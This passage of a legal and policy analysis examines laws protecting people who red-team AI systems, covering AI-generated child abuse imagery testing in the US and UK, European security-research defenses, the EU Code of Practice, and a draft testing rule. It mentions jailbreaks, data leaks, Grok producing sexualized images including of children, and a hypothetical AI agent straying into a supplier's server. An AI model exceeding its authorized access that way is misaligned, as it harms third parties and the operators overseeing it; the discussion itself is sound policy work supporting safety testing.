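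The rules for images of invented children are less settled. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography made without real children. A later statute, Section 1466A, survives because it covers only legally obscene images, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* (CSAM means child sexual abuse material). Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) concluded that the First Amendment protects only some AI-generated material.

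In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), prosecutors accused a man of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of fictional minors. A federal trial court in Wisconsin dismissed the private possession charge but let the production and distribution charges proceed. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* calls the decision a reminder of the constitutional right to possess obscene material privately. The decision does little to protect testers, because they have to produce the images and the court let the production charge stand.

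A tester also can't know in advance which rules will apply, because a model may reproduce a real child's face from its training data, and lawyers may disagree about whether a picture is obscene. Federal law gives a defense to people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them. This defense might help after an accident, but it doesn't cover making the images, and a sizable test would exceed the limit.

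Part of this law is unclear, but its clearest part is a prohibition. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that federal law protects neither companies nor researchers who run these tests. Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing under their own laws, but those exemptions don't prevent federal prosecution.

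There is direct evidence that the law deters testing. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, told Mithani that its staff would do more red teaming if they could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. In 2024, the Copyright Office looked for similar evidence about Section 1201 and found none. Thorn is only one organization, but its mission gives it a strong reason to want the tests done.

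Other organizations have continued some form of testing. In 2024 several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed to principles written by Thorn that include red teaming for AI-generated abuse images. Anthropic says its own experts test for child exploitation material but has not explained how they handle the legal risk. Few companies discuss the subject publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing the law has prevented.

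### What developers test instead

Developers mostly test for this ability indirectly, to stay within the law. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group, describes testing with lawful substitutes and related scenarios instead of illegal content. Thorn suggests that developers assume a model can combine the elements of an illegal image if it can produce each one separately.

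This shows whether a model might be dangerous, but not how often its safeguards would stop the illegal result. A developer could wrongly judge a model unsafe when its safeguards work well, or trust a filter that performs well on lawful requests but badly on illegal ones. The Tech Coalition accepts that legal limits reduce what tests can reveal, but thinks the tests still provide meaningful information.

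Developers who remove dangerous material from their training data still need to test the model, because it may be able to produce such material anyway. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown, described early results to Mithani from a study using harmless pictures. Her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

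Lawful tests can still expose serious faults. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok made three million sexualized images in 11 days from December 2025 into January 2026, of which about 23,000, or less than 1%, depicted children. xAI could have tested for sexualized images of adults without making anything illegal, so legal risk is a weak explanation for the failure as a whole. Pfefferkorn put more weight on legal risk in a *New York Times* essay that January, arguing that current law "frightens companies" from testing properly. A Pixel Envy blog post about the essay, *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, raises the possibility that some companies may not care to test.

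Even a lawful test can produce an illegal image by accident, and the company must then report it. In the United States, reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The Tech Coalition has written a standard form that companies can use to tell the center when an image came from a test, so investigators don't waste time looking for a suspect or a victim.

### Proposals for Congress

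Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow statute protecting companies that run these tests. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much like its 2022 policy on security research, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one. A company could also negotiate a private agreement with the department, but that would not work for large numbers of companies.

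No bill now in Congress appears to protect people who test a model's output. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) announced the closest one, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would have NIST write guidance on finding and removing abuse images from training data. Developers who followed the guidance would get limited protection from liability, with exceptions for conduct such as gross negligence, according to LegisTrack, a bill-tracking site. The bill would not protect someone who produced an illegal image while testing a finished model. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to Legilist, another tracker. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

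OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) proposes that states create a safe harbor for good-faith safety research and red teaming, and that the federal government protect tests involving images. OpenAI also wants states to make clear that trying to produce abuse images with a prompt is a crime even if the model refuses. If states did this without creating the safe harbor, testers would be worse off, because a prosecutor could charge them even when the model refused. OpenAI describes the safe harbor as one for "providers", so outside researchers might not qualify.

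### The British scheme

The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that on November 12, 2025, the British government announced it would let "authorised testers" check before release whether AI models can produce illegal images of children. The government did this by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that the law blocked companies from testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they could not check whether their safeguards worked. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed approved tests only of tools for generating child abuse images. The amendment extended approved testing to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

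Parliament enacted the scheme in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on June 29, 2026. Those sections let a government minister, the Secretary of State, make regulations that give approved testers a defense to a list of offenses, including making and possessing indecent images of children. The testing must be meant to find out whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether it was built or adapted to do so. The sections authorize no one without such regulations, and by early December 2026 the government appeared to have issued none and approved no testers, so British developers were in much the same legal position as before.

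The act doesn't limit approval to particular kinds of organization. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) names AI developers and child protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online. The *Delegated powers memorandum* adds that the minister could approve government staff. A university could presumably apply, but the act doesn't entitle it to approval.

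Most of the safeguards will depend on the regulations. A minister promised the House of Lords "rigorous conditions", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), but the act doesn't specify them. The act lets the government attach conditions to an approval, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees to recover costs, and make it an offense, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they don't vote on individual testers.

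### Approved testers or a general defense

Britain could instead have given a defense to anyone who tests in good faith, as some European countries do for security research. Section 72 of the same act, which is not yet in force, contains a similar defense. The section makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a tool built or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Defendants have a defense if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

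| | Closed list of approved testers | General good-faith defense |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People the government has approved | Anyone who can prove a proper purpose |
| When someone examines the tester's purpose | Before the test | After an arrest or charge |
| Main danger for the public | Too few tests, or tests only by friendly bodies | Offenders pose as researchers |
| Main danger for an honest tester | The government refuses or withdraws approval | A court doesn't believe the explanation |

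The closed list suits this subject better. A general defense works reasonably well for hacking because a researcher and a thief usually behave differently after they get into a system. Here an offender and a tester might have the same model, the same prompts and the same pictures. An offender could keep a few notes about safeguards and claim to be a tester. A court might reject that claim, but by then the images would exist, and some might show real children. Under a general defense, an honest tester would also risk arrest, and a charge alone could end a career. Approval in advance would remove much of that risk.

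Pfefferkorn has suggested a different closed group, made up of a company's employees and contractors. This would make it harder for an impostor to claim protection, and companies could start work without waiting for a government office. But the company would choose everyone who tests its product, so it could exclude critics. The British scheme could be more independent, since the government can approve a charity that has no contract with the developer.

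The act still lets the government decide who may test. A charity that needs a minister's permission may hesitate to embarrass them, for example by reporting that a model used in government has failed. The act doesn't require the government to publish the list of testers, explain refusals, or release the results. Fees could keep out small organizations. These problems are fixable. For example, the regulations could require the government to publish its criteria and allow rejected applicants to appeal.

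A small group of testers will also miss a lot. Many AI-generated abuse images come from open models that had real abuse images in their training data, and offenders also modify ordinary models to make them. Approved testers can check a commercial model before release, but they can't examine every altered copy. The IWF reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

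### Objections to protecting testers

Child-protection campaigners have reason to distrust legal immunity for technology companies. *A Trojan Horse in Congress*, by NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, blames three decades of online abuse on Section 230, an earlier immunity that protects websites from liability for what users post. The group was not discussing tests, and a testing defense can be much narrower. It can excuse the images a company makes during an approved test while leaving the company fully liable for the model it sells. Safer red teaming would reduce companies' legal risk, but it should mainly benefit the children whose faces might otherwise appear in the images. Pfefferkorn has encountered the view in Congress that it would only help "Big Tech".

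Some campaigners in Britain argued that the government needed to do more, according to the BBC. One gap is that the act permits tests but doesn't require them, so a careless developer can ignore the scheme. A duty to test would close this gap, but imposing one before developers can test legally would be unfair. Developers may already face liability if they don't test. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), who include a Bavarian cybercrime prosecutor, find in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that people who provide a generative model can risk criminal liability for abuse images that its users make.

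The civil-liberties objection is that people should not need the government's permission to do research or to make lawful images. In the United States this objection has a constitutional basis, because the First Amendment protects some of the material. The British scheme largely avoids the problem because it works as a defense, excusing approved testers from existing crimes without forbidding anyone else to do what was already legal. An American version should do the same. An objection that is harder to answer is that British ministers can create new offenses for testers by regulation, with less debate than an ordinary bill, though the maximum penalty is a fine.

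### More than one kind of permission

Most AI testing doesn't need approval in advance. A government list of people allowed to check a hiring tool for racial bias would exclude independent researchers and prevent very little harm. Approval makes sense when a test produces evidence that is itself seriously illegal, and creating that evidence does harm that nobody can undo.

Even an approved tester may need other permissions. Suppose a charity approved by the British government tests an American company's image generator over the internet. The approval covers a list of offenses that doesn't include unauthorized access to a computer, so the charity still needs the company's consent. If the service runs in Virginia, the illegal image may also exist on the company's computers there, and British approval is no defense in an American court. The charity could avoid both problems by testing a copy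 of the model in Britain, if the company would supply one.

A list also doesn't help researchers who never meant to run this kind of test. Someone studying how often an image generator makes sexual pictures of adults could get an illegal image of a child without asking for it. That person needs a clear rule about accidents, such as protection for anyone who stops, reports the image at once and keeps no copy. Without such a rule, researchers may avoid image generators entirely, even for legal tests.

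## European laws that protect people who test systems

Belgium and Portugal have each created a legal defense for security testers. Anyone may look for flaws in someone else's system without asking permission, and will not be punished if they meet a list of conditions. Neither country requires government approval in advance, unlike Britain's scheme for image generators. The German and British governments have promised similar reforms, but neither appears to have passed one by early December 2026.

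### Belgium

Until 2023, someone who broke into a Belgian system without permission committed a crime even if they only wanted to report a flaw. DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023) explains that legislators changed this by amending a network security law. The amendment protects any person or company, including employees of the organization being tested. The protection began on February 15, 2023, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), and a newer law with clearer conditions took effect in October 2024.

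A tester has to report both to the system's owner and to the national authority, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), which explains the conditions in guidance last updated in August 2025. A short first report is due "within 24 hours after the discovery of a potential vulnerability". A full report, with steps for reproducing the flaw, is due within 72 hours. The time is counted from when the tester should reasonably have known of the flaw, which leaves some time to check that it is real.

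Anyone who misses a deadline loses the protection. This is harsh on a hobbyist who finds a flaw just before a holiday. But it also discourages the stockpiling of flaws that Park and Thomas heard about in their interviews, because a researcher who keeps a flaw secret for a year cannot use the protection.

The tester may do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw. If a demonstration works "on a small scale", the tester must not go further. A researcher who collects ten thousand phone numbers to show how large a leak is would almost certainly lose the protection, whereas the Justice Department's definition does not settle that case.

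Depending on the context, the CCB can consider it proportionate to access systems without authorization, copy data, intercept communications and possess hacking tools. It is likely to reject malware, phishing, denial-of-service attacks, password theft and deleting data. Testers must also delete collected data within a reasonable time after the report, though they may keep it securely during legal proceedings.

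In Belgium, testers may be paid only if they agreed on it with the organization beforehand, for example through a bug bounty. Asking for a reward after reporting a flaw is therefore riskier there than under the US charging policy, which doesn't settle that case. Testers also may not use the flaw for their own benefit without a contract. A security startup that breaks into a company to advertise its skills could fail this condition even if it reported everything on time.

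The law restricts researchers most when they publish. They may discuss a type of flaw in general terms, but they need the CCB's consent to reveal the particular flaw, how to exploit it or whose system has it. The CCB consults the organization and weighs how severe the flaw is and whether a fix is in place. If it makes no decision within 90 days of a formal request, the researcher may assume it has no objection. But the CCB can still refuse, so a researcher whose career depends on publishing cannot know before starting whether it will consent.

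Testers need a written agreement to test some systems, including those of the police, the military, the intelligence services, the courts and the CCB. This exception is understandable, but it means the law does not protect uninvited tests of some of the country's most sensitive systems.

A tester who meets the conditions has a justification that a court can recognize, which is stronger protection than a prosecutor's promise. The CCB reviews whether the tester complied, sometimes together with prosecutors, but the judicial authorities make the final decision. The tester therefore gives the state a detailed account of a break-in before anyone has confirmed that the defense applies. The CCB reduces this risk by accepting anonymous reports, and it advises testers to keep logs to prove what they did and when.

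### Portugal

Portugal's government published Decree-Law 125/2025 on December 4, 2025, and it took effect on April 3, 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity*. The decree added Article 8-A to the country's cybercrime law. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) translates the article's title as "Acts Not Considered Offenses Due to Public Interest in Cybersecurity".

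The Portuguese article is stricter about motive than the Belgian law. A tester must act solely to find flaws that they did not create, and must aim to improve security by disclosing them. They may earn their normal professional pay but may not seek other financial gain. A salaried employee of a security firm can meet this condition easily. An independent researcher who hopes for a bounty might not meet it unless the bounty program already authorizes the test.

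The tester must tell the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, CNCS, about the flaw. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* stresses that this disclosure must be immediate. A court would have to decide how long "immediately" lasts, so the deadline is less clear than Belgium's 24 hours, even though it sounds stricter. The law also bans much the same methods as the CCB's guidance, and it requires testers to keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw.

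### Germany's unfinished reform

Under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, a person who gets past a safeguard to reach data not meant for them can go to prison for up to three years. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper from Germany's computer science society, point out that this applies whatever the person's motive and even if they never read the data. A researcher who reports a flaw may therefore be confessing to a crime. German courts convicted an IT specialist who found a serious flaw in Modern Solution's online-shopping software and entered a password-protected system to check it. The Constitutional Court refused to hear the case. Petersen and colleagues say that companies often thank people who report flaws, but that publicity about this case is enough to discourage direct reports. Some volunteers instead report flaws through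 the federal security office, BSI, or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, which overloads both organizations.

Germany's justice ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz, proposed in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2024) that access would not be unauthorized if the person meant to find and report a security flaw and the act was "necessary to establish the security flaw" (translated). The person could report the flaw to whoever is responsible for the system, the provider that runs it, the maker of the software or the BSI. The same exclusion would apply to intercepting and altering data.

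This is stronger protection than Belgium's because the offense would not cover the conduct. It also has far fewer conditions.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal | German draft of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | No intent to defraud or harm | Solely to find flaws and improve security | Intent to find a flaw and report it to someone who can get it fixed |
| Payment | Only if agreed beforehand | Normal professional pay only | No separate rule |
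| Methods | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary, with a list of banned methods | Necessary to establish the flaw |
| Reporting deadline | 24 hours, then 72 hours for the full report | Immediately | None |
| Data | As little as possible, deleted within a reasonable time | Confidential, deleted within ten days of the repair | No separate rule |
| Publication | With the CCB's consent, or after 90 days without a decision | No approval step among the main conditions | No separate rule, but a plan only to publish is not enough |

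With so few conditions, a German case would depend mostly on what the tester intended. The ministry expected courts to infer this from the facts, so claiming good intentions would not protect a thief. An honest tester who kept no records might also have trouble. The Belgian deadlines help here because a timely report is easy to prove.

The ministry acknowledged the objection that saving effort does not justify entering someone's system without consent. It answered that several parties may have rights in one system, and that a search for flaws seldom stays within preset limits. Cathedral's agents ran into this problem when they reached Anthropic's records through other companies' software. Carmakers have the same problem, according to Petersen and colleagues, because a complete test can require consent from the maker of every component.

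Patrick Schönowski of the Mittelstandsbund, an association of smaller businesses, warned that uninvited hackers might change data or make it public, and that a company may lack the money to fix the flaw they find. Under the draft, anyone who deliberately harmed a company could still be prosecuted. The draft doesn't help a company that can't afford the repair, although criminals could find the same flaw whether or not a researcher had reported it.

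Researchers' advocates objected that the ministry's draft left some laws unchanged. One is section 202c of the code, which punishes people who prepare for a break-in, including by making programs for that purpose. The ministry thought a change unnecessary because the Constitutional Court had already held that liability depends on the maker's intention, not on what the program can do. heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* accepts that this may be correct but argues that it should be written into the law, because researchers were already misreading section 202c. A rule that only specialists understand can deter people almost as much as a ban. The draft also left copyright and trade-secret law unchanged, so a researcher who takes a program apart could still face a claim from its owner.

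The draft of November 2024 never became law. In April 2025 the technology trade group Bitkom used an entry in the parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister des Bundestags, *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts*, 2025) to urge the new government to take up the reform again. The governing parties have made legal certainty for security research a goal of their coalition agreement. But the computer science society's own entry, filed in August 2026, still referred to the 2024 draft, which suggests that no newer text existed.

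### Britain's promised defense

Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act, dates from 1990. In December 2025, Security Minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at a defense to protect researchers "as long as they meet certain safeguards". The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, reported his remarks in *Security Minister* (2025).

According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the strict safeguards under discussion the following spring said the defense would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Testers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. Officials said about 300 people held this accreditation, in an industry that employs nearly 70,000.

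If a scan showed that a hospital's server ran software with a known flaw, the proposed British rules would not let the tester check whether the server was actually vulnerable, so the warning to the hospital might be wrong. A Belgian tester has to send steps for reproducing the flaw within 72 hours, but a tester following the British rules often could not write those steps.

Accredited testers would also have to do the work personally. This seems to rule out supervising a junior colleague, and the people briefed on the plans said nobody had addressed AI agents. It is unclear whether using an agent to scan thousands of systems overnight would count as doing the work personally. Computer Weekly quotes a supporter of reform who argued that attackers already use AI to find flaws faster than people can sort them, so a law that makes defenders hesitate to do the same widens the attackers' lead.

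The government reportedly fears that a broad defense would protect criminals, especially if it let people enter attackers' computers to study them. Limiting the defense to accredited researchers would make impostors easier to exclude. But Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that such a rule would "criminalise the individual, not the act". If two people ran the same careful scan, only the accredited one would have a defense.

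On December 9, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of "national reckoning"* (2026) repeated the government's promise of a legal defense "so cyber security companies can test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution". Companies that have the owner's permission already face little risk of prosecution, so the defense would matter mainly for uninvited tests. The wording leaves it unclear whether the defense would cover people who do not work for a company. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the accompanying plan does not specify who would qualify or under what safeguards. According to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), the government intends to make the change in a National Security Bill, which it had not yet published as of December 9. The terms reported in May may therefore have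 changed.

### Evidence on results

No good evaluation of these laws appears to exist. The CCB's guidance gives no count of reports before and after 2023, and no study seems to have collected complaints from companies or counted the prosecutions that the Belgian defense prevented. Portugal's article has been in force for only eight months.

The number of reports to Belgium's CCB could rise sharply without any more testing. Before 2023 a researcher could write to a company and tell nobody else, but now researchers need to notify the CCB to get protection. A more useful measure would be the number of valid flaws that companies fixed, compared with the number in a similar country that had not changed its law.

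British campaigners say that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is weak evidence, because perhaps nobody has looked for such trouble, and Germany is an odd example, since its researchers are still asking for the kind of reform the British campaigners want. But it counts against the prediction that a legal defense for researchers would quickly make hackers impossible to convict. Belgium has had such a defense for almost four years, and no such problem has come to light.

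### AI systems under the Belgian and German rules

Belgian law protects people who look for vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in a digital product or service that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". A chatbot that reveals a stranger's phone number has such a weakness, but a hiring tool that ranks women below men probably does not, because it does harm without anyone exploiting it.

Dangerous answers are harder to classify. Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, a cyber threat includes any potential action that could harm a system, its users, or other people. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to help a stranger write malware, a researcher could argue that the weak safeguard is a flaw that a threat can exploit. That argument is weaker when a chatbot gives a patient bad medical advice without being tricked. The German draft is narrower because it covers only a "security risk" of an information technology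 system.

Many AI tests need no defense against a hacking charge. A researcher who asks a chatbot for biased answers from their own account probably does not get past a safeguard to reach protected data, as the German offense requires. The gap matters when the researcher goes further, such as by entering a hiring company's database to compare the applicants it rejected. That researcher would struggle to meet the Belgian conditions even if bias counted as a vulnerability, because measuring bias takes many people's records and the law requires testers to take as few as possible. The result may also appear only after weeks of analysis, which makes it hard to say when the 24 hours began.

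Location is a bigger obstacle for tests of commercial chatbots. The Belgian law applies to systems in Belgium, wherever their owner is headquartered. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium warns that foreign law may apply to systems elsewhere and may not offer equivalent protection. This could affect a researcher in Ghent who tests a chatbot that runs on computers in Virginia. None of these laws stops a company from closing a researcher's account.

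### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. AI developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models after release, and to publish the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

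They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model and publishing the results. That should give evaluators the two protections that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, against lawsuits and against account bans. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Belgian researchers may have to wait about twice as long for an answer from the CCB.

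The promise covers evaluators whom the company has accepted, so someone who buys a subscription and starts testing cannot count on it. The chapter also concentrates on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control over a model, so a study of racial bias in tenant screening would be unlikely to get access. Because companies make these commitments to the Commission, an evaluator who loses an account would probably have to complain to the Commission's AI Office, which might not act.

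By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise to evaluators. Meta refused to sign. It still has to obey the AI Act, but only Meta's own policies protect people who test its models.

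## What clear rules would have to specify

No law or company promise protects every kind of AI testing, and each leaves out different kinds. Comparing how four of them would treat the same five tests shows what a clearer rule would have to settle.

### Five tests compared

Clear rules would have to cover several kinds of cases. In the simplest, a researcher uses a jailbreak from their own paid account to get medical advice that a chatbot's safeguards should block. Another researcher, whom the company has banned, opens a new account to keep looking for a data leak. Someone else runs a script that asks thousands of questions to find out whether the chatbot gives women worse advice than men. In another case, a researcher's prompt makes the chatbot print a stranger's phone number, and the researcher stops, reports the leak that day and keeps no copy. Finally, a security firm has a company's permission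 to test its systems, but the firm's AI agent strays overnight into a supplier's server.

The table covers cases in which the company has adopted HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research and listed the tested system, and the researcher reports the results. The Belgian column covers only cases in which the computers are in Belgium. "Protected" means that the rule permits or excuses the test.

| Test | US copyright law (Section 1201) | CFAA and charging policy | HackerOne-style promise | Belgian statute |
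|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak from the researcher's own account | Protected, on the Copyright Office's reading | Protected | Protected | Unclear |
| New account after a ban | Protected, on the same reading | Unclear | Protected from a lawsuit, exposed to another ban | Protected if the new account was necessary to find the leak |
| Thousands of automated queries for bias | Protected, on the same reading | Protected, unless the researcher means to disrupt the service | Protected | Unclear |
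| Another user's data appears | Probably protected | Unclear | Protected from the company, exposed to claims by others | Protected if the researcher meets the deadlines |
| Agent enters a supplier's system | Unclear | Unclear | Exposed | Unclear |

The legality of the new account under the CFAA depends on whether closing the old one amounted to a clear order to stop. Prosecutors should decline the case either way, because looking for a data leak is security research, but the company could still sue. The stranger's phone number is a harder case than an ordinary answer because it came from another customer's conversation. Under copyright law, NTIA's argument that extracting a model's hidden instructions can be circumvention might apply to the phone number too, since the company tries to keep both from customers.

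In the Belgian column, the jailbreak and bias tests are unclear because a weak safeguard may not count as a vulnerability, and biased advice probably doesn't. Perhaps neither researcher needs a defense just for asking questions, though.

The agent test is the only one without clear protection in any column. The company cannot give permission on its supplier's behalf. Under the CFAA, a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the access, and Section 1201 applies only if the agent got past a lock such as a login system. Belgian law does not require the supplier's consent, but it does require each step to be necessary and proportionate, which the company would struggle to show if it did not know what its agent was doing. The 24-hour reporting period might also have begun during the night, when the company should have been watching the agent.

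### What a rule has to settle

Lawmakers would first have to decide which faults the rules cover. The text that the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers supported in 2024 covers "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". That list is easy to apply to a racist chatbot, but it does not clearly include an AI agent that deletes its user's files by mistake. Senator Warner suggested covering "safety" flaws, which he took to include bias and other harmful outputs. A rule covering any fault that could harm users or other people would be broader still and probably need fewer amendments, but it would leave more room for argument.

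The rule also has to allow for mixed motives, since most researchers hope to publish or get paid as well as to fix something. Protecting work done "mainly" to fix a problem would suit them better than protecting only work done "solely" for that purpose.

Anyone should be able to qualify, with or without an institutional affiliation, because independent researchers have had the most trouble getting permission. The exception is tests that could produce illegal images of children, where advance approval makes more sense.

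The rule must also cover systems whose operators have not agreed to testing, or it will add little for people who study commercial chatbots. It should distinguish sending prompts as a customer from breaking into the company's servers. Downloaded and built-in models need separate treatment. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that is not about security.

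Limits on harm need careful wording. IBM (2025) requires testing to be designed to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". An accurate report of a serious fault could harm IBM's reputation, so a company with a similar rule could argue that publishing the report breaks it. A statute could avoid this by naming the harms it prohibits, such as disrupting a service or destroying data.

A limit on how much data researchers may collect has to depend on the research question. One phone number is enough to prove a leak, but measuring bias takes many cases. Researchers can often invent those cases, as Wilson and Mislove planned to do with fictitious job seekers, and the rule could require this where practical.

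Rules on closing accounts are harder to settle. If the law forced companies to keep every self-described researcher as a customer, criminals would claim to be researchers to keep their access. A more modest rule would let a company close an account without making every later test by that person a crime.

Rules for reporting and publication need to vary with the type of fault. The details of a security flaw can help an attacker, so it makes sense to delay publishing them. A finding that a chatbot gives women worse advice is little use to an attacker, and the public has an interest in hearing it soon. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, discuss publishing code that others may misuse as a separate legal risk. Permission to run a test should therefore not automatically include permission to release the attack program.

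The guide also has separate sections on the CFAA, copyright, Section 1201 and contract law. A defense under only one of these leaves the researcher open to a claim under another. The exemption that researchers sought in 2024 would have had this weakness.

Testing may also involve other companies, such as suppliers or the developer whose model runs inside someone else's chatbot. The rule should specify the tester's obligations to them. It should also leave the final decision on good faith to a court or another independent body, since a company embarrassed by a report has an incentive to question the tester's motives.

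### Precise rules or a general standard

The main design choice is between precise rules and a general standard of good faith. A precise rule might allow up to 1,000 automated requests a day. A researcher can tell without a lawyer whether they are within that limit, and a judge can easily check it too. But someone copying a model could stay under the limit on each of 50 accounts, while an honest researcher who sent 1,001 requests would lose protection.

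Precise rules also go out of date. The Librarian dropped the list of devices in the Section 1201 security exemption after three years. The state laws on frontier AI have a similar weakness, since they do not cover a capable model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations.

A general standard adapts to new methods, but it may not reassure researchers enough to run a test. In the earlier hypothetical example, the chance of a lawsuit was 1% if the law permitted the test and 9% if it did not, and the researcher would drop the project if the overall chance rose above 3%. That researcher has to be at least 75% sure that the standard covers the test, because 75% of 1% plus 25% of 9% is 3%. The researcher would run ordinary tests under such a standard but drop unusual ones, which may be the ones nobody else has tried.

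Lawmakers can also draft a rule that is both restrictive and unclear. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) criticizes the copyright provisions on security testing as "both too narrow and too vague". They allow only tools whose sole purpose is security testing, and the government has discretion in interpreting the other limits. The article also criticizes the charging policy for having too few concrete, detailed provisions.

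The best option is probably a general standard with a list of safe practices. A researcher who follows the list can count on protection, and one who departs from it can still argue that the test met the standard. The list's legal effect matters as much as its contents. IBM also combines a general definition with specific requirements, but researchers must meet all of them to qualify, which narrows the protection. Belgium's reporting deadlines have the same effect.

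Cautious lawyers may still treat the list as the limit of what is legal. The Copyright Office had a similar worry about granting an exemption in 2024. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by stating that departing from the list is not evidence of bad faith. They can also have an agency update the list every year or two, so Congress does not have to vote on each new testing method.

Researchers could also ask about borderline cases in advance, as HackerOne advises. This helps only if the company answers, and in the 2017 study, most of the companies that researchers wrote to never replied or never reached a decision. A statute could let researchers proceed if a company does not answer within 30 days. Belgium has a similar rule for publication, which applies if its cybersecurity center has not made a decision within 90 days.

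### An illustrative rule

A short rule along these lines might read:

1. Anyone may test an AI system that they have lawfully obtained or that is open to the public, to find a fault that could harm its users or other people, if their main aim is to get the fault fixed or made known.
2. Testers must not deliberately disrupt a service, damage data or demand payment for silence. They may collect other people's data only as far as necessary to show the fault.
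3. Testers who find a security flaw or a leak of personal data must tell the operator within 72 hours, and must wait 90 days before publishing details that would help an attacker. They may publish other findings at any time.
4. Testers who prove that they met these conditions have a defense to charges and lawsuits over the test under computer-access law, Section 1201 and the operator's terms of service. The operator may close an account, but this does not by itself end the defense.
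5. A court must presume that testers met the first two conditions if they used only their own accounts and invented data, stayed within published request limits and kept a log. Departing from these practices is not evidence of bad faith.
6. Testers who enter another party's system by accident keep the defense if they took reasonable precautions, stopped as soon as they noticed and told the owner within 24 hours. They must pay the owner's reasonable costs.

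The rule works fairly well for the bias test. Suppose the researcher writes 10,000 medical questions, sends each one twice, changing only the patient's sex, and spreads the 20,000 requests over two weeks to stay within the published limits. The patients are invented and the log is complete, so a court would presume good faith. The company could not win a lawsuit over the use of a script, and the researcher could publish immediately.

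However, the company could still close the account after 6,000 requests. It could also change the model before the researcher got back in, which would spoil the comparison. The rule does even less for someone studying a tenant-screening model that its maker sells only to landlords. A researcher who pretended to be a landlord to get access would probably fall outside the rule. Outsiders may therefore be unable to test some of the systems where bias does the most damage. A defense does not require companies to give researchers access, so lawmakers would have to impose that duty separately.

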